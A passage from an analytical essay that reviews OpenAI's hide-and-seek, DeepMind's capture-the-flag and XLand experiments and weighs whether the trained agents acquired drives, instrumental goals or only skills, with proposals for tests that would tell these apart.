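Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) report the closest replication in *SRL*, which presents a system for training on thousands of processors. They used the same environment, network and training settings as the original study and reached ramp defence up to five times faster. When they doubled the arena's size, agents took almost twice as long to reach ramp defence with the same computing power. They describe the first four stages and do not report box surfing. Yi Wu worked on both studies, so the replication is not fully independent. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) also reports four stages, using the corner-room arena with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp, where every agent could see everything.

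Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, changed more of the original experiment. Their agents could fly, so they replaced ramps with windows and doors that hiders could block. They report that hiders built shelters after 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million in the original, but the original figure counts 240-step games, not individual steps. They also guided the hiders through four levels of difficulty and rewarded them for closing a door or window. Because this training directly encouraged fort building, the result is weak evidence on whether it emerges from hiding alone. In a comparison run of 3.3 million steps without the levels, the hiders only learned to run away.

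### Rewarding novelty instead

Nobody paid the hide-and-seek agents for handling objects. To see how far a direct incentive to explore would get, Baker and colleagues trained other agents in the same kind of world with no opponents' game to play, only a bonus for novelty. Their main method was count-based exploration, in which the program counts how often it has been in each state $S$ and pays

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{N(S)}}$$

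where $N(S)$ is the count. A first visit pays 0.1 and the hundredth pays 0.01. These agents started in one quarter of the arena, so that there was always somewhere new to go.

The result depended heavily on what counted as a state. When the state included only the boxes' positions on the floor, the agent moved around a lot and pushed boxes about. When it also included the boxes' rotation and velocity, or everything a team of agents could observe, the agents moved less and moved the boxes much less. The program divided each measurement into 30 bins, so by a rough count one box has 900 possible positions, but 24.3 million possible states once its angle and its velocity in two directions are included. With that many states, a slight nudge or twist produces a new one almost every time, so the agent gains little extra by pushing the box across the room.

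A second method, random network distillation, uses a network's prediction error as the bonus instead of explicit counts. One network with fixed random weights turns each situation into a list of numbers, and another network learns to predict them. The error is usually large in situations the second network has rarely been trained on. The method did slightly better than counting when the agents observed everything.

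From this comparison, Baker and colleagues argue that competition scales better with complex worlds and produces behaviour more relevant to humans. Their evidence comes partly from watching the agents and partly from a count of movement, which they offer as a proxy for meaningful interaction. The proxy is rough, because an agent that locks its boxes and sits inside them can be doing something more organised than one that keeps them moving. They also point out that count-based exploration worked best only when people chose the interesting measurements by hand, while self-play needed no such choice. That is true of the reward, but the designers of hide-and-seek had already made many choices about the rules and objects.

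The comparison shows that agents can learn organised ways of using objects without any reward for novelty or for contact with objects. It doesn't show whether they also came to seek either one for its own sake during training.

### Five new tasks

If fort building is a skill, agents should be able to use it for other goals. Baker and colleagues tested their hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks and compared the agents' performance with that of agents trained on the counting bonus and of untrained networks.

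| Task | What the agent had to do | Agents from hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls to the left and right; a small added network then reads the count from the agent's memory | Slightly worse than agents trained on the counting bonus |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order that it has to discover, using ramps to cross between rooms | Slightly better than both |
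| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Enclose a cylinder with boxes | Same final reward as an untrained network, reached slightly later |

The shelter result is the most striking, because hiders spend much of their training putting boxes around themselves, yet they had no advantage over a network trained from scratch when they had to put boxes around a cylinder.

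Baker and colleagues also tested policies saved at each of the six stages. On lock and return, performance improved with every stage, and the last policy did 20% better than the first. Performance on object counting was very good in the running-and-chasing stage and then got worse. On the two construction tasks, the policy from before any tool use did about as well as the later ones, so learning to build forts didn't help the agents build other things.

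OpenAI concluded that the agents had a latent skill for moving objects precisely, but that a small amount of training was not enough for them to use it in other contexts. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' knowledge is too entangled to reuse piece by piece. On that view, the three successes came from reusing ways of perceiving the arena, while building shelters would have required reusing a skill. Igor Mordatch, a team member, told Quanta Magazine that the agents' behaviour seemed humanlike, but it was not clear that their knowledge was organised in a humanlike way.

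The test itself may explain part of the failure. Before retraining, Baker and colleagues replaced each policy's final layer, which turns the network's internal activity into actions, with random values. An agent that had learned to build a shelter would have lost the connection between that skill and its movements. The tests therefore measure how quickly an agent can recover and redirect a skill, which is harder than demonstrating it. Even so, if an agent could use a skill in only one setting and had to start again as a beginner in the next, it would have that skill only in a rather narrow sense.

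Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, told Quanta Magazine that it is unclear whether such work aims to train agents for one niche or to reproduce the ability of humans and other higher animals to solve problems on the spot. The transfer results look more like training for a niche.

### Adding food

In three further experiments, Baker and colleagues changed what the agents were rewarded for. In one, five food pellets lay near the centre of the arena. After the preparation phase, each pellet gave the hiders +1 per step as long as a hider was close enough to see it and no seeker could see any hider. The hiders learned to build their forts around the food. Their food consumption dropped while the seekers were learning to chase, rose when the hiders built their first forts, levelled off when the seekers learned to use the ramps, and rose again when the hiders learned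 to secure them.

In the next experiment, a food pellet vanished when a hider reached it and another appeared elsewhere in a central square, so the next pellet could appear outside a hider's small fort. When the square's sides were a fifth as long as the arena's, the three hiders learned to fence in the whole square after about 45 billion steps of experience. With sides a sixth as long, they needed only 15 billion. With sides a quarter as long, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. That square had 56% more area than the largest one they enclosed. Either their eight boxes were not enough to secure it, or the hiders never learned how during training.

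The third game removed hiding from the reward. Seekers earned 3 points for each of 50 pellets they collected, and hiders lost the same amount. The designers expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. Instead, after about 70 billion steps, the hiders learned to use the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move, to push them into a corner and wall them in with elongated boxes. Two hiders pushed, while the third followed at a distance and closed the trap once the other two were clear.

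Apart from a penalty for being near walls, these hiders' reward depended only on how much the seekers ate, though an observer might describe them as protecting the food. Two seekers in a corner are easier to enclose than 50 pellets spread over a square with sides two-thirds as long as the arena's. The penalty also affected how the hiders trapped the seekers. Normally, they lost a point for being too close to a wall after the preparation phase. Without this penalty, they learned the trap in half the time, and one of them stayed inside it with the seekers. When it applied throughout the game, they stayed near the middle and used a long box to push the seekers away, which took twice as long to learn.

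These experiments show, across different agents, how closely strategies follow what training rewards. They can't show whether one agent would change its strategy if the reward changed, because each group learned under its own rules. Transferring hiders trained in the original game to the food-protection game would be more informative. If they still built forts around themselves while the seekers ate the food, that would be a first hint of a habit or drive.

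### The four tests applied

The best evidence comes from arenas where the hiders needed new means of hiding. In the random arenas, they had to build with whatever was there, which might be three boxes in one game and two boxes and a wall in the next. Baker and colleagues also put trained agents, without further training, into arenas with more hiders, ramps or boxes than they had ever met. With four ramps instead of two, or six hiders instead of three, the hiders' reward fell only gradually. So the same policy can keep the hiders hidden in many layouts. This is consistent with a broad skill, an instrumental goal or a drive to stay hidden.

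The evidence about the ramps is weaker. In one environment, hiders dragged ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them, and in the other they pulled them indoors. Separate agents learned these two methods, each over many millions of games, so the difference doesn't show that the same hider would pursue one result by different means. Nobody disabled the locks to see whether a trained hider would find another way to put a ramp out of reach.

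No one offered the hiders a reward for giving up what they were pursuing, either. The closest case is the hiders who ignored the moving food, since they went without a reward that others had collected. But they could eat only while hidden, so they never had to choose between food and safety, and hiding was also rewarded. They may never have discovered the larger fort. The agents had no energy level that could act as an internal state like hunger. Their networks had a memory, but Baker and colleagues report no test of whether anything in it made the agents more or less inclined to build.

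The experiments did not test whether the behaviour continues when it is no longer rewarded, which is the test that matters most here. The hiders do work for 96 steps without reward, but that work leads to reward later, so they would act the same way if building a fort were only a means to an end. The five new tasks removed the seekers, but they also introduced a new reward and further training, and resetting the final layer meant that the old behaviour could not simply carry on.

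*Visual Hide and Seek* (2019), a later study of other agents, addresses a related question. It made hiders faster or slower, or gave them an extra reward for not being seen, and then examined what the networks had learned to represent. However, each variant was trained from scratch, so no agent lost a reward it had learned to earn. A short search found no later studies that probed the goals of OpenAI's agents.

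Such a study was possible in principle. The public archive, *Environment generation code for Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, contains the environments and several saved policies that anyone can run, including one for the arena with the corner room. An experimenter could remove the seekers and see whether the hiders still pulled the ramp into the room and blocked the doors.

If they did, the result would still be ambiguous, because a hider gets no information about seekers it can't see. In an ordinary game, the seekers may be behind a wall for the whole preparation phase, so an arena without seekers can look exactly like one where they are waiting outside. The hiders could be building the fort as a precaution. The saved policies have never had a reason to learn that a sign, like the blue floor in the earlier example, means no seekers are coming.

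## Evolved internal rewards in DeepMind's capture the flag

The hide-and-seek agents all learned from a reward formula that their designers had fixed, but for capture the flag, DeepMind let the reward itself evolve. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents on this mode of the video game Quake III Arena and reported the results in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), a later version of which appeared in *Science* in 2019. Each agent learned from its own internal reward, while a second process resembling natural selection favoured the internal rewards of agents that won. Of the famous experiments, this one is the most likely to have given its agents an evolved drive.

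### Thirteen events

Two teams of two start at opposite ends of a map that changes from game to game. To capture a flag, a player has to touch it in the other team's base and carry it home, and its own team's flag must be there when it arrives. Tagging an opponent sends it back to its base and makes it drop any flag it was carrying. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents see the game at 84 by 84 pixels and choose an action 15 times a second, or 4,500 times per game.

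An agent gets one reward for all 4,500 choices it makes in a game, and discounting makes that reward even harder to learn from. Jaderberg and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward one minute away counts for about 0.01% of its full value, and the final result counts for practically nothing at the start of a game. Agents that received only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss did not learn to play.

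The designers therefore used 13 events for which the game registers points, and they decided which events were good and which were bad.

| Event | Sign | Points in Quake |
|---|---|---|
| Agent captures the flag | + | 6 |
| Teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| Agent tags an opponent who has the flag | + | 2 |
| Agent tags an opponent who doesn't | + | 1 |
| Agent picks up or returns a flag (two events) | + | 1 each |
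| Teammate picks up or returns a flag (two events) | + | 0 |
| Opponent tags the agent, with or without the flag (two events) | − | 0 |
| Opponents capture, pick up or return a flag (three events) | − | 0 |

Each agent trained with DeepMind's full method, called FTW ("For The Win"), had a table with one weight for every event. When an event occurred, the agent received that event's weight as its reward. The weights started at random sizes between 0.1 and 10, with the signs shown above. Quake's own points served as a hand-set reward for comparison.

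### Two objectives

The inner objective is the one from which an agent learns to play:

$$J_{\text{inner}}(\pi_p \mid \mathbf{w}_p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{w}_p(\rho_{p,t})\right]$$

Here $\rho_{p,t}$ is the event the game registers for agent $p$ at step $t$, and $\mathbf{w}_p$ is that agent's table of weights. The average is over many maps, teammates and opponents. Reinforcement learning changes the policy $\pi_p$ to maximize this reward while the table stays fixed.

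The outer objective judges the table by its results:

$$J_{\text{outer}}(\mathbf{w}_p,\phi_p) = \mathbb{P}\left(\text{the team of } \pi_p^{\mathbf{w},\phi} \text{ wins}\right)$$

The symbol $\phi_p$ stands for training settings such as the learning rate, and $\pi_p^{\mathbf{w},\phi}$ is the policy an agent learns from that table with those settings. The inner objective counts only the points for the 13 events. The outer objective depends only on the match result, so a table is good if an agent that pursues its points wins.

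Jaderberg and colleagues optimised the outer objective with population-based training, which trains many agents at once and periodically replaces weaker ones with altered copies of stronger ones. The agents played with and against each other, and the matchmaking favoured players of similar skill because an even match is the most informative.

### One round of selection

The following numbers are invented, but the procedure is the one in the 2018 preprint. Agent A has a rating of 1,000 and agent B has 1,100. These are Elo ratings, as in chess, which convert a gap in skill into a chance of winning. For a team of two As against a team of two Bs, the gap counts twice, and A's chance is

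$$\frac{1}{1+10^{200/400}} \approx 0.24$$

A therefore replaces its own network, table and training settings with copies of B's. Each weight in the copied table then has a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%. Suppose B's table gives a reward of 1.00 for picking up the flag and 0.70 for tagging an opponent, and the tagging weight in A's copy rises to 0.84.

Suppose A can either tag an opponent in one second or pick up the flag in three, but not both. Under B's table, the tag is worth $0.70 \times 0.99^{15} = 0.60$ and the flag is worth $0.99^{45} = 0.64$, so training favours the flag. Under the altered table, the tag is worth 0.72, so training favours the tag. A has B's network, so at first it plays exactly like B. Its behaviour changes only as it learns from the altered table, which can't change again for at least 1,000 games. If the change helps A win, other agents will eventually copy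 it. If A falls behind, it will copy another agent and the change will disappear.

In the preprint, the losing agent copies the better one if its estimated chance of winning is "less than 70%". This is an odd threshold, because taken literally it would make an agent with a 49% chance copy one with 51%. The intended rule may have been that the stronger agent needs at least a 70% chance, which would require a rating gap of about 74 points. In a report on the *Science* publication, the technology magazine IEEE Spectrum gave a third version, in which the weaker agent's chances must be less than 70% as high as the stronger one's. That means a 41% chance, or a gap of 31 points.

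The literal reading is more plausible than it looks. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) used much the same method to train simulated football players at DeepMind, and an agent could be replaced once its expected win rate against another fell below 47%. The threshold affects how quickly a successful table spreads and how much variety the population keeps, but all three readings give the same result for A.

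### What the internal reward added

*Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind's announcement of the *Science* version, compared the agents' ratings over 450,000 games. Agents that learned only from winning stayed close to random play. Agents trained through self-play with Quake's points became competent but levelled off below strong human players. The FTW agents passed average humans after roughly 100,000 games and strong ones after roughly 180,000.

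This comparison doesn't isolate the internal reward, because the FTW agents also trained in a population and had a network with a fast and a slow part, which helped them use their memory. A separate test in the preprint comes closer. It removed the opponents and counted how many flags two copies of an agent brought home per match:

| Agent | Flags |
|---|---|
| Self-play, Quake's points | 9 |
| Population, Quake's points | 14 |
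| Population, evolved internal reward | 23 |
| The same with the fast and slow network (FTW) | 37 |

The step from 14 to 23 is the best available estimate of what the internal reward contributed, at least for this task, but it combines the effect of evolving the weights with that of giving more events a weight. Quake's points are zero for seven of the 13 events, including every bad one, whereas the FTW agents started with a weight for all 13. Some of the gain may therefore come from the designers' longer list and would have appeared without evolution. Training a population with the same 13 signs but fixed weights would test this.

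In a tournament with 40 people, teams of two humans captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two FTW agents. The agents reacted faster and tagged more accurately than the humans. Jaderberg and colleagues later trained agents with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds, but strong human players still won only 21% of their games against them.

Two professional games testers had twelve hours to look for weaknesses in the agents. On maps that were new in every game, the testers won 25% of the time and drew 6.3%. On a single complicated map, which the agents had never trained on, the testers were winning consistently after six hours. They did this by working out which routes the agents preferred, sketching maps, and coordinating their captures to avoid those routes. The agents' repeated use of these routes resembles a habit, but it is weak evidence of one, because their networks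 were fixed during the matches and they couldn't learn from a defeat.

### How the weights and the behaviour moved

Jaderberg and colleagues plotted three of the 13 weights over the 450,000 games. The agents' weight for picking up the opponents' flag was large early in training and later shrank. The weight for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture both doubled.

To follow behaviour over the same period, DeepMind's researchers cut games into two-second pieces and used a program to sort them into 32 clusters. One cluster showed agents waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear, a tactic they discovered early. Following a teammate became very common midway through training and then mostly vanished. Defence of the home base came back towards the end, when the penalty for captures by the opponents had grown.

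The table has no reward for being near a teammate, so following one was an emergent strategy. DeepMind explains that the agents stopped doing this as they learned to cooperate in a more complementary way, presumably because two players in the same place can't attack and defend at once. The change counts against a lasting drive for company, but the agents were still learning, and training can remove a drive as well as a skill. The four tests concern what an agent does after its reward is removed and its network stops changing.

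Home defence returned as the penalty grew, which suggests that the internal reward shaped behaviour. The evidence would be stronger if someone had held the penalty at its early value and found that defence stayed rare. The agents' opponents were also improving, which could have made defence more useful regardless of the internal reward values.

The weights may also have moved partly by chance. An agent had to play at least 1,000 games between copies, so it could copy others at most about 450 times. With a 5% chance of changing each time, a given weight would change about 22 times. Fourteen rises and eight falls are enough to double it, and if rises and falls were equally likely, at least 14 of the 22 changes would be rises about one time in seven. An agent also copies a whole network together with the table, so a useless weight can spread because it belonged to a good player. Chance would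 be a poor explanation if the same weights rose in repeated runs from different starting points.

### Rewards as products of selection

The theory behind this kind of training is older. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, asked where an animal's rewards come from. Reinforcement learning usually takes the reward as given, but an animal's brain produces its own reward signals, and evolution shaped the systems that produce them. They therefore treated the reward function as something to search for:

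$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}_{E}\big[F(h_{r,E})\big]$$

In this formula, $E$ is an environment drawn from a range of environments, $h_{r,E}$ is the life history of an agent that learns from reward $r$ in that environment, and $F$ is fitness, a score for the whole history. The best reward is the one that leads agents to the highest average fitness. In capture the flag, fitness is winning, the environments are the maps and other players, and $r$ is the table of weights.

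The agents that learned only from winning failed, which shows that the best reward need not be fitness itself. *Continuously evolving rewards in an openended environment* describes the same difficulty for a simulated animal. An animal rewarded only for each surviving offspring would first have to perform several unrewarded behaviours, possibly many times, and would be unlikely to do so by chance.

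Singh and colleagues used their framework to explain curiosity. They conclude that evolution built in a reward for exploring, just as it built in one for food. Hull's followers might have said instead that an animal explores because exploring has previously led to food. But such a learned reward, which psychologists call secondary, fades unless the animal keeps getting the original one, and exploring stays rewarding even when it doesn't lead to food. Children also explore very soon after birth, and hungry rats will sometimes explore a new place instead of eating. In Singh and colleagues' account, there is no sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards, which differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to fitness.

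By that standard, the 13 weights are built-in rewards, all for events fairly closely tied to winning. A capture contributes to a win directly, and a tag does so by delaying an opponent. The method could not discover a less direct reward, such as one for looking around, because the list included no such event. Earlier computer scientists had tried less restricted methods. In 1991, for example, David Ackley and Michael Littman evolved whole networks that evaluated situations for simulated creatures.

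The football agents of Liu and colleagues also had internal rewards with several components, but each component had its own evolving discount factor, so an agent could be short-sighted about one and far-sighted about another. During training, the agents went from pursuing simple individual rewards to putting relatively more weight on the result of the game. Selection thus made the internal reward more like the outer objective. An internal reward may be mainly a temporary aid, most useful while an agent is too weak to learn from the result itself. In capture the flag, the internal reward could not fully converge on the outer objective, because the reward table had no entry for winning and the discount factor was fixed.

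Animals also differ from these agents in what they inherit. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), simulated agents inherit a slightly altered reward function from a parent, learn from it during their lives and die of hunger or old age, and no central program picks winners. An FTW agent receives the winner's entire trained network, which already contains what earlier agents learned, so it depends much less on its reward table than an animal does on its inherited rewards. One way to measure the table's effect would be to train one new network with the final table and another with an early table, then compare their progress.

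Other methods allow richer internal rewards. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) trained a module to produce the reward, then observed that reward for 100,000 steps in each of several video games. The reward for most actions varied through a game, which indirectly confirms that the module had learned more than a constant preference for some buttons over others. By contrast, an FTW table gives a tag the same reward whether the team is ahead or behind.

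### How close this comes to a drive

The case for an evolved drive starts with the difference between each agent's internal reward, which evolution shaped, and winning matches, which evolution selects for. Hunger differs from having descendants in the same way. An agent could collect a lot of internal reward from tags and still lose the match. DeepMind's announcement says the internal reward lets agents generate "their own internal goals, such as capturing a flag".

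The trained network also predicts its future internal reward, and it computes this prediction and its actions from the same internal activity. The hide-and-seek agents used separate networks for the two. The prediction changed in response to seeing the flag and other agents. Singh and colleagues draw a close parallel between the slope of a value function, which points towards better situations, and the pull that Berridge calls "wanting". Jaderberg and colleagues also found a single artificial neuron that was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. A network can represent where a flag is and how much reward usually follows without pursuing the flag for its own sake, but experimenters could suppress or amplify these signals to help test whether it does.

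However, people chose the 13 events and their signs. Evolution changed weights by 20%, so it could adjust how much a tag counted but could never turn a penalty into a reward or the reverse. This limits what we can learn from the weights about which rewards selection would produce without those human choices. It doesn't settle whether the agents have a drive, since a drive could come from a reward that a person wrote entirely by hand.

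A more serious objection is that the reward table is part of the training process, and the trained network can play without it. Turner's argument applies to policy-gradient training of this kind, and it implies that the table may have given the network a drive to tag opponents, or only the skill to tag them when doing so helps.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, describe an internal reward with a more lasting role. Their learner first gets social rewards from a caregiver and trains a model to predict them. When the caregiver leaves, the learner continues to learn from the model's predicted rewards. In their simulations, this prevented the learner from unlearning what the caregiver had taught. The FTW agents did not continue to learn after training, so their reward tables had no comparable role.

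Suppose that an FTW team is ten captures ahead with twenty seconds left. Tagging opponents no longer helps the team win, but each tag still earns points under the reward table. If the agents keep hunting opponents, someone who compares the outer objective with natural selection could call this a drive, much as people still eat sweets that do nothing for their survival. Under the definition used here, however, a drive has to persist where it no longer serves the training reward. The table is the training reward and still gives points for tags, so the hunting would show only that the agents had learned to earn those points.

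The match without opponents could have been a better test. Agents trained on the full game captured 37 flags in it, compared with 44 for agents trained specifically to fetch flags, so much of their skill carried over. It is unclear how much of the difference came from guarding a base that nobody was going to attack. Jaderberg and colleagues published heat maps of where the agents went in these matches, but they used the test to measure cooperation in navigation. Like a hider in an empty arena, an agent that sees no opponents may also have good reason to expect them nearby.

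The other tests give mixed results. The agents succeeded on new maps and with unfamiliar teammates, so they can reach the same results by different routes, but a broad skill, an instrumental goal or a drive could each explain that. Nobody tested whether the agents would leave the flags alone if rewarded for it. There is no equivalent of hunger, since the tenth tag in a game earns the same reward as the first. On the evidence so far, the internal reward resembles an animal's drives in how it arose, but the experiment doesn't show whether the trained agents resemble animals in what they pursue.

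### The previous reward as an input

The network's inputs complicate the claim that the reward matters only in training. At each step, the network receives the current picture, its previous action and its previous reward, $r_{t-1}$. Since Jaderberg and colleagues define $r_t$ as the internal reward and describe the agents as playing from pixels and game points alone, the reward input probably continued after training, so these agents could detect a change in their reward. Most trained networks cannot, which is why an experimenter learns so little from changing the reward formula.

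The network may use the number only as information. If a tag gives a reward of 0.84 and a teammate's capture gives 2.10, an agent can tell from the number which event just happened, even if the capture took place on the far side of the map. Because the network has memory, it could in principle also adjust its play during a game to whatever has been earning reward, which would bring it closer to what Turner calls a reward optimizer. But training put little pressure on the network to learn this, because an agent's reward table never changed during a game and no event ever went from good to bad.

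An experimenter could freeze the network and send it −0.84 instead of +0.84 after every tag. The experiment would also need a control in which −0.84 arrives at random moments, because an unfamiliar input might disrupt the agent's play in general. If the agent tagged less only when the negative number followed its tags, it would be choosing actions partly for the reward they bring. If it kept tagging, it would not be doing so for the internal reward. It could be tagging out of habit, to win the match, or because it has a drive to keep opponents away from the flag. Disabling tagging would help test for that drive, since an agent that had it should look for another way to keep opponents away.

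## XLand agents, which are given a new goal in every game

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a later DeepMind project. XLand agents receive a new goal at the start of each game, as an input to their network, whereas winning at capture the flag meant the same thing in every game. Researchers call such agents goal-conditioned and write their policy as $\pi(a|s,g)$, where $g$ is the goal. An experimenter can therefore change what an XLand agent is supposed to achieve without retraining it, which was impossible with the hiders.

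### Worlds and goals

A program builds each world from tiles at different heights, joined by ramps, and scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs over them. Two or three players see the world in the first person. Each player has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player for three. A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes.

Goals consist of simple statements that are true or false at any moment, such as "I am holding the yellow sphere" or "the black cube is on the orange floor". XLand has 212 of them, built from four relations: near, on, seeing and holding. A goal can offer several options, each of which may require several statements to be true or false at once. The player earns 1 point on every step when at least one option holds:

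$$r_g(s) = \max_i \min_j \phi_{ij}(s)$$

Here $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 if requirement $j$ of option $i$ is met in state $s$ and 0 if it isn't. The minimum is 1 only if all of an option's requirements are met, and the maximum is 1 if any option is complete. In hide-and-seek, each player's goal has one requirement. The seeker must see the opponent, and the hider must not be seen by the opponent.

Players know their own goals but not each other's, and the goals may conflict. To measure competitiveness, Stooke and colleagues list the possible combinations of true and false for the statements that make up the goals. They take the combinations that reward at least one player and calculate the share that don't reward everyone. Suppose one player is rewarded for holding the yellow sphere and the other for being near the yellow pyramid. One of the four combinations rewards both players, two reward only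 one and one rewards neither, so competitiveness is 2/3. It is 1 in hide-and-seek and 0 when both players have the same goal.

The researchers estimate that a grid of 9 by 9 tiles allows more than $10^{16}$ different landscapes, and that the statements allow more than $10^{37}$ two-player games. The agents trained on about 700,000 games. The researchers saved 13 copies of the last agent, one every 10 billion steps, so that agent's generation alone trained for at least 120 billion steps.

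### How the training chose its tasks

Most randomly chosen tasks would teach an agent little, like badly uneven matches in self-play. Before a task entered training, the agent and a policy that acted at random each tried it ten times. In an example from Stooke and colleagues, a task qualified if the random policy averaged less than 5 points, the agent outscored the random policy by more than 2 points in all ten games, and the agent never scored more than 450 of the possible 900. As the agent improved, old tasks became too easy and harder ones began to qualify. Population-based training adjusted the thresholds.

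The researchers trained five generations of agents this way. For the first 4 billion steps of each new generation, an extra training term pushed the agent's choices towards those of the best agent from the previous generation. The best agents also joined the pool of other players.

The first two generations had a different reward, which the researchers call self reward-play:

$$r^{\text{srp}}_t = |r_t - r_{t-1}|$$

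Self reward-play rewards an agent whenever its goal changes from unsatisfied to satisfied or back. An agent whose goal is to hold a sphere gets a point for picking it up and another for putting it down, but nothing for continuing to hold it. Stooke and colleagues introduced self reward-play because the ordinary reward discouraged agents from touching things. The agents can't see their reward, so any change they make might accidentally end it. With both self reward-play and task selection, agents starting from scratch earned some reward in 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps, while agents without either learned nothing useful.

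From the third generation on, agents trained on the ordinary reward. They imitated their predecessors only on steps that followed an unrewarded state, so they copied what the earlier agents did before reaching a goal but not afterwards. This matters for explaining the experimentation described below.

### Why average reward was not the measure

A perfect player can score hundreds of points in some XLand games but only a few in others. Suppose agent A scores the maximum of 800 in one game and zero in three games where the maximum is 50. Agent B scores 400 in the first game and 40 in each of the others. A averages 200 and B averages 130, even though A scores nothing in three of the four games.

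Stooke and colleagues therefore divided each score by the best score that any mixture of their known agents could achieve with that goal. After this division, A scores 100%, 0%, 0% and 0%, and B scores 50%, 80%, 80% and 80%. They then compared agents at every percentile from the worst task up to the median. They counted one agent as better only if it scored at least as high at every one of these percentiles and higher at one or more, so excelling in fewer than half the games can't make up for failing in the rest.

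The final test used 1,678 combinations of worlds and games that were absent from training, each with seven different sets of other players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. The second generation's best agent earned some reward in 91% of them but scored only 23% at the 10th percentile. The final agent earned some reward in 95% and scored 82% at the 10th percentile and 112% at the median. Scores can exceed 100% because they are relative to the performance of a fixed set of earlier agents. The researchers found that the remaining tasks were impossible even for a human, mostly because they required making another player hold something or stand somewhere.

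An agent counts as earning some reward if it is rewarded on just one step out of 900, so the percentiles are a better measure of competence. The final agent never earned a point on six of the 42 tasks in a separate set that the researchers designed by hand.

### Behaviour in unfamiliar games

The best-known behaviours come from single games that the researchers picked out. In one, the agent had to reach a purple pyramid on an upper floor that had no ramp, a situation that never occurred in training. The agent walked around and started throwing objects. After about five seconds a slab landed against the upper floor, and the agent froze it in place and walked up. Its prediction of future reward jumped only once the slab was in position, so this looks more like a lucky throw that the agent recognised than a plan. The behaviour was probably not reliable. In another of the 42 tasks, the agent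 must use objects to reach a higher floor, and it never scored there. It also failed when it needed several ramps.

In another game the agent had to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one but not near each other. It pushed all three together, looked at them, and kept rearranging them until, after about 50 seconds, the purple cube was in the middle. It looked again and stopped. Stooke and colleagues suggest that when the agent can't work out a solution, it tries things and checks the result. They don't report how often it does so.

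The researchers did measure how agents treat each other, by playing all 13 saved copies of the final agent against one another, 1,000 times per pairing, in three games. In hide-and-seek, later copies were better in both roles, although that game was not part of training. In a version of Chicken, a player who dominates a cooperative partner has two ways to score instead of one, but if both try to dominate, neither scores by doing so. Later copies cooperated more with copies of themselves and dominated the early, weaker ones more. Cooperation therefore depended on the partner, which is not what we would expect from a general drive to cooperate.

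In the third game, an agent could use either of two equally distant spheres, one of which the other player also wanted. With more training, agents increasingly left the contested sphere alone, though this did not necessarily earn them more reward in this game. They may have learned to avoid conflict in other games, where doing so did increase their reward, and kept doing it here. That could be a habit or a weak drive, but they lost nothing by leaving the contested sphere, so the game doesn't test whether they would give up reward to avoid a conflict.

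### Inside the network

To find out what the final agent's network represented, Stooke and colleagues recorded its activity at 180,000 moments of play and sorted similar patterns into 900 groups. They counted a fact about the game as represented if the groups could be used to tell whether it was true with at least 80% accuracy. This figure was the average of the accuracy when the fact was true and the accuracy when it was false, so guessing would give 50%.

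By this standard, the network represented whether its goal was currently satisfied. It had to infer this from the picture and the goal, because the policy receives no reward as input. This makes it more plausible that the agent stopped moving the cubes because it recognised success. But the network did not represent the state of every relation in its goal, which suggests that it mainly tracked the option it was pursuing.

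An XLand agent uses part of its value function while it plays, whereas the hiders played without theirs. Its network predicts how much reward each option would bring, and these predictions influence its actions. In one selected game, an agent was carrying a black pyramid to an orange floor when a yellow sphere came into view. The predicted value of an option that required the pyramid to be near the sphere rose sharply, and the agent took the pyramid there instead. This switch is what one would expect if reaching the orange floor was an instrumental goal.

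The researchers use "content" state as their label for one pattern of activity, which appeared at the end of two successful games. The pattern goes with success, but the probes give no evidence of a feeling. The probes also only read the network's activity, and nobody suppressed the signal for a satisfied goal to see whether the agent would start moving things again.

### Changing the goal in the middle of a game

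The most direct evidence against a drive for any particular outcome comes from 500 tasks in which researchers changed the agent's goal input mid-game. The agent pursued the first goal for half the length of a normal game, then had a full game's length to pursue the second. It did almost exactly as well as the same agent with its memory wiped at the moment of the change, even though goals had never changed mid-game in training.

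If pursuing the yellow sphere for half a game had created a lasting drive to reach it, the agent should have scored lower after the switch. The same abilities served whichever goal the agent was given, which fits the definition of a skill. Retraining gave similar evidence. On a selection of hand-designed tasks, 30 minutes of further training raised the agent's reward by 340% on average, while a new network given the same training usually learned nothing. The hide-and-seek agents' earlier experience had helped them little or not at all in new tasks, but they had also lost their final layer before retraining.

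The network's design makes the goal-swap result less surprising. Its memory processes what the agent sees without information about the goal, which enters only later. Stooke and colleagues suggest that this is why the agent can change goals so easily. The tests were also simple, since the other players stood still and each goal was a single statement.

The agent might still have a more general drive to satisfy whatever goal appears in its input. The XLand results don't show whether it has this drive or seeks reward, because satisfying the goal and getting reward always coincided during training. Stopping the reward but leaving the goal in place wouldn't settle the question, since this agent, like the hiders, couldn't notice the change.

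### AdA, an agent that learns between attempts

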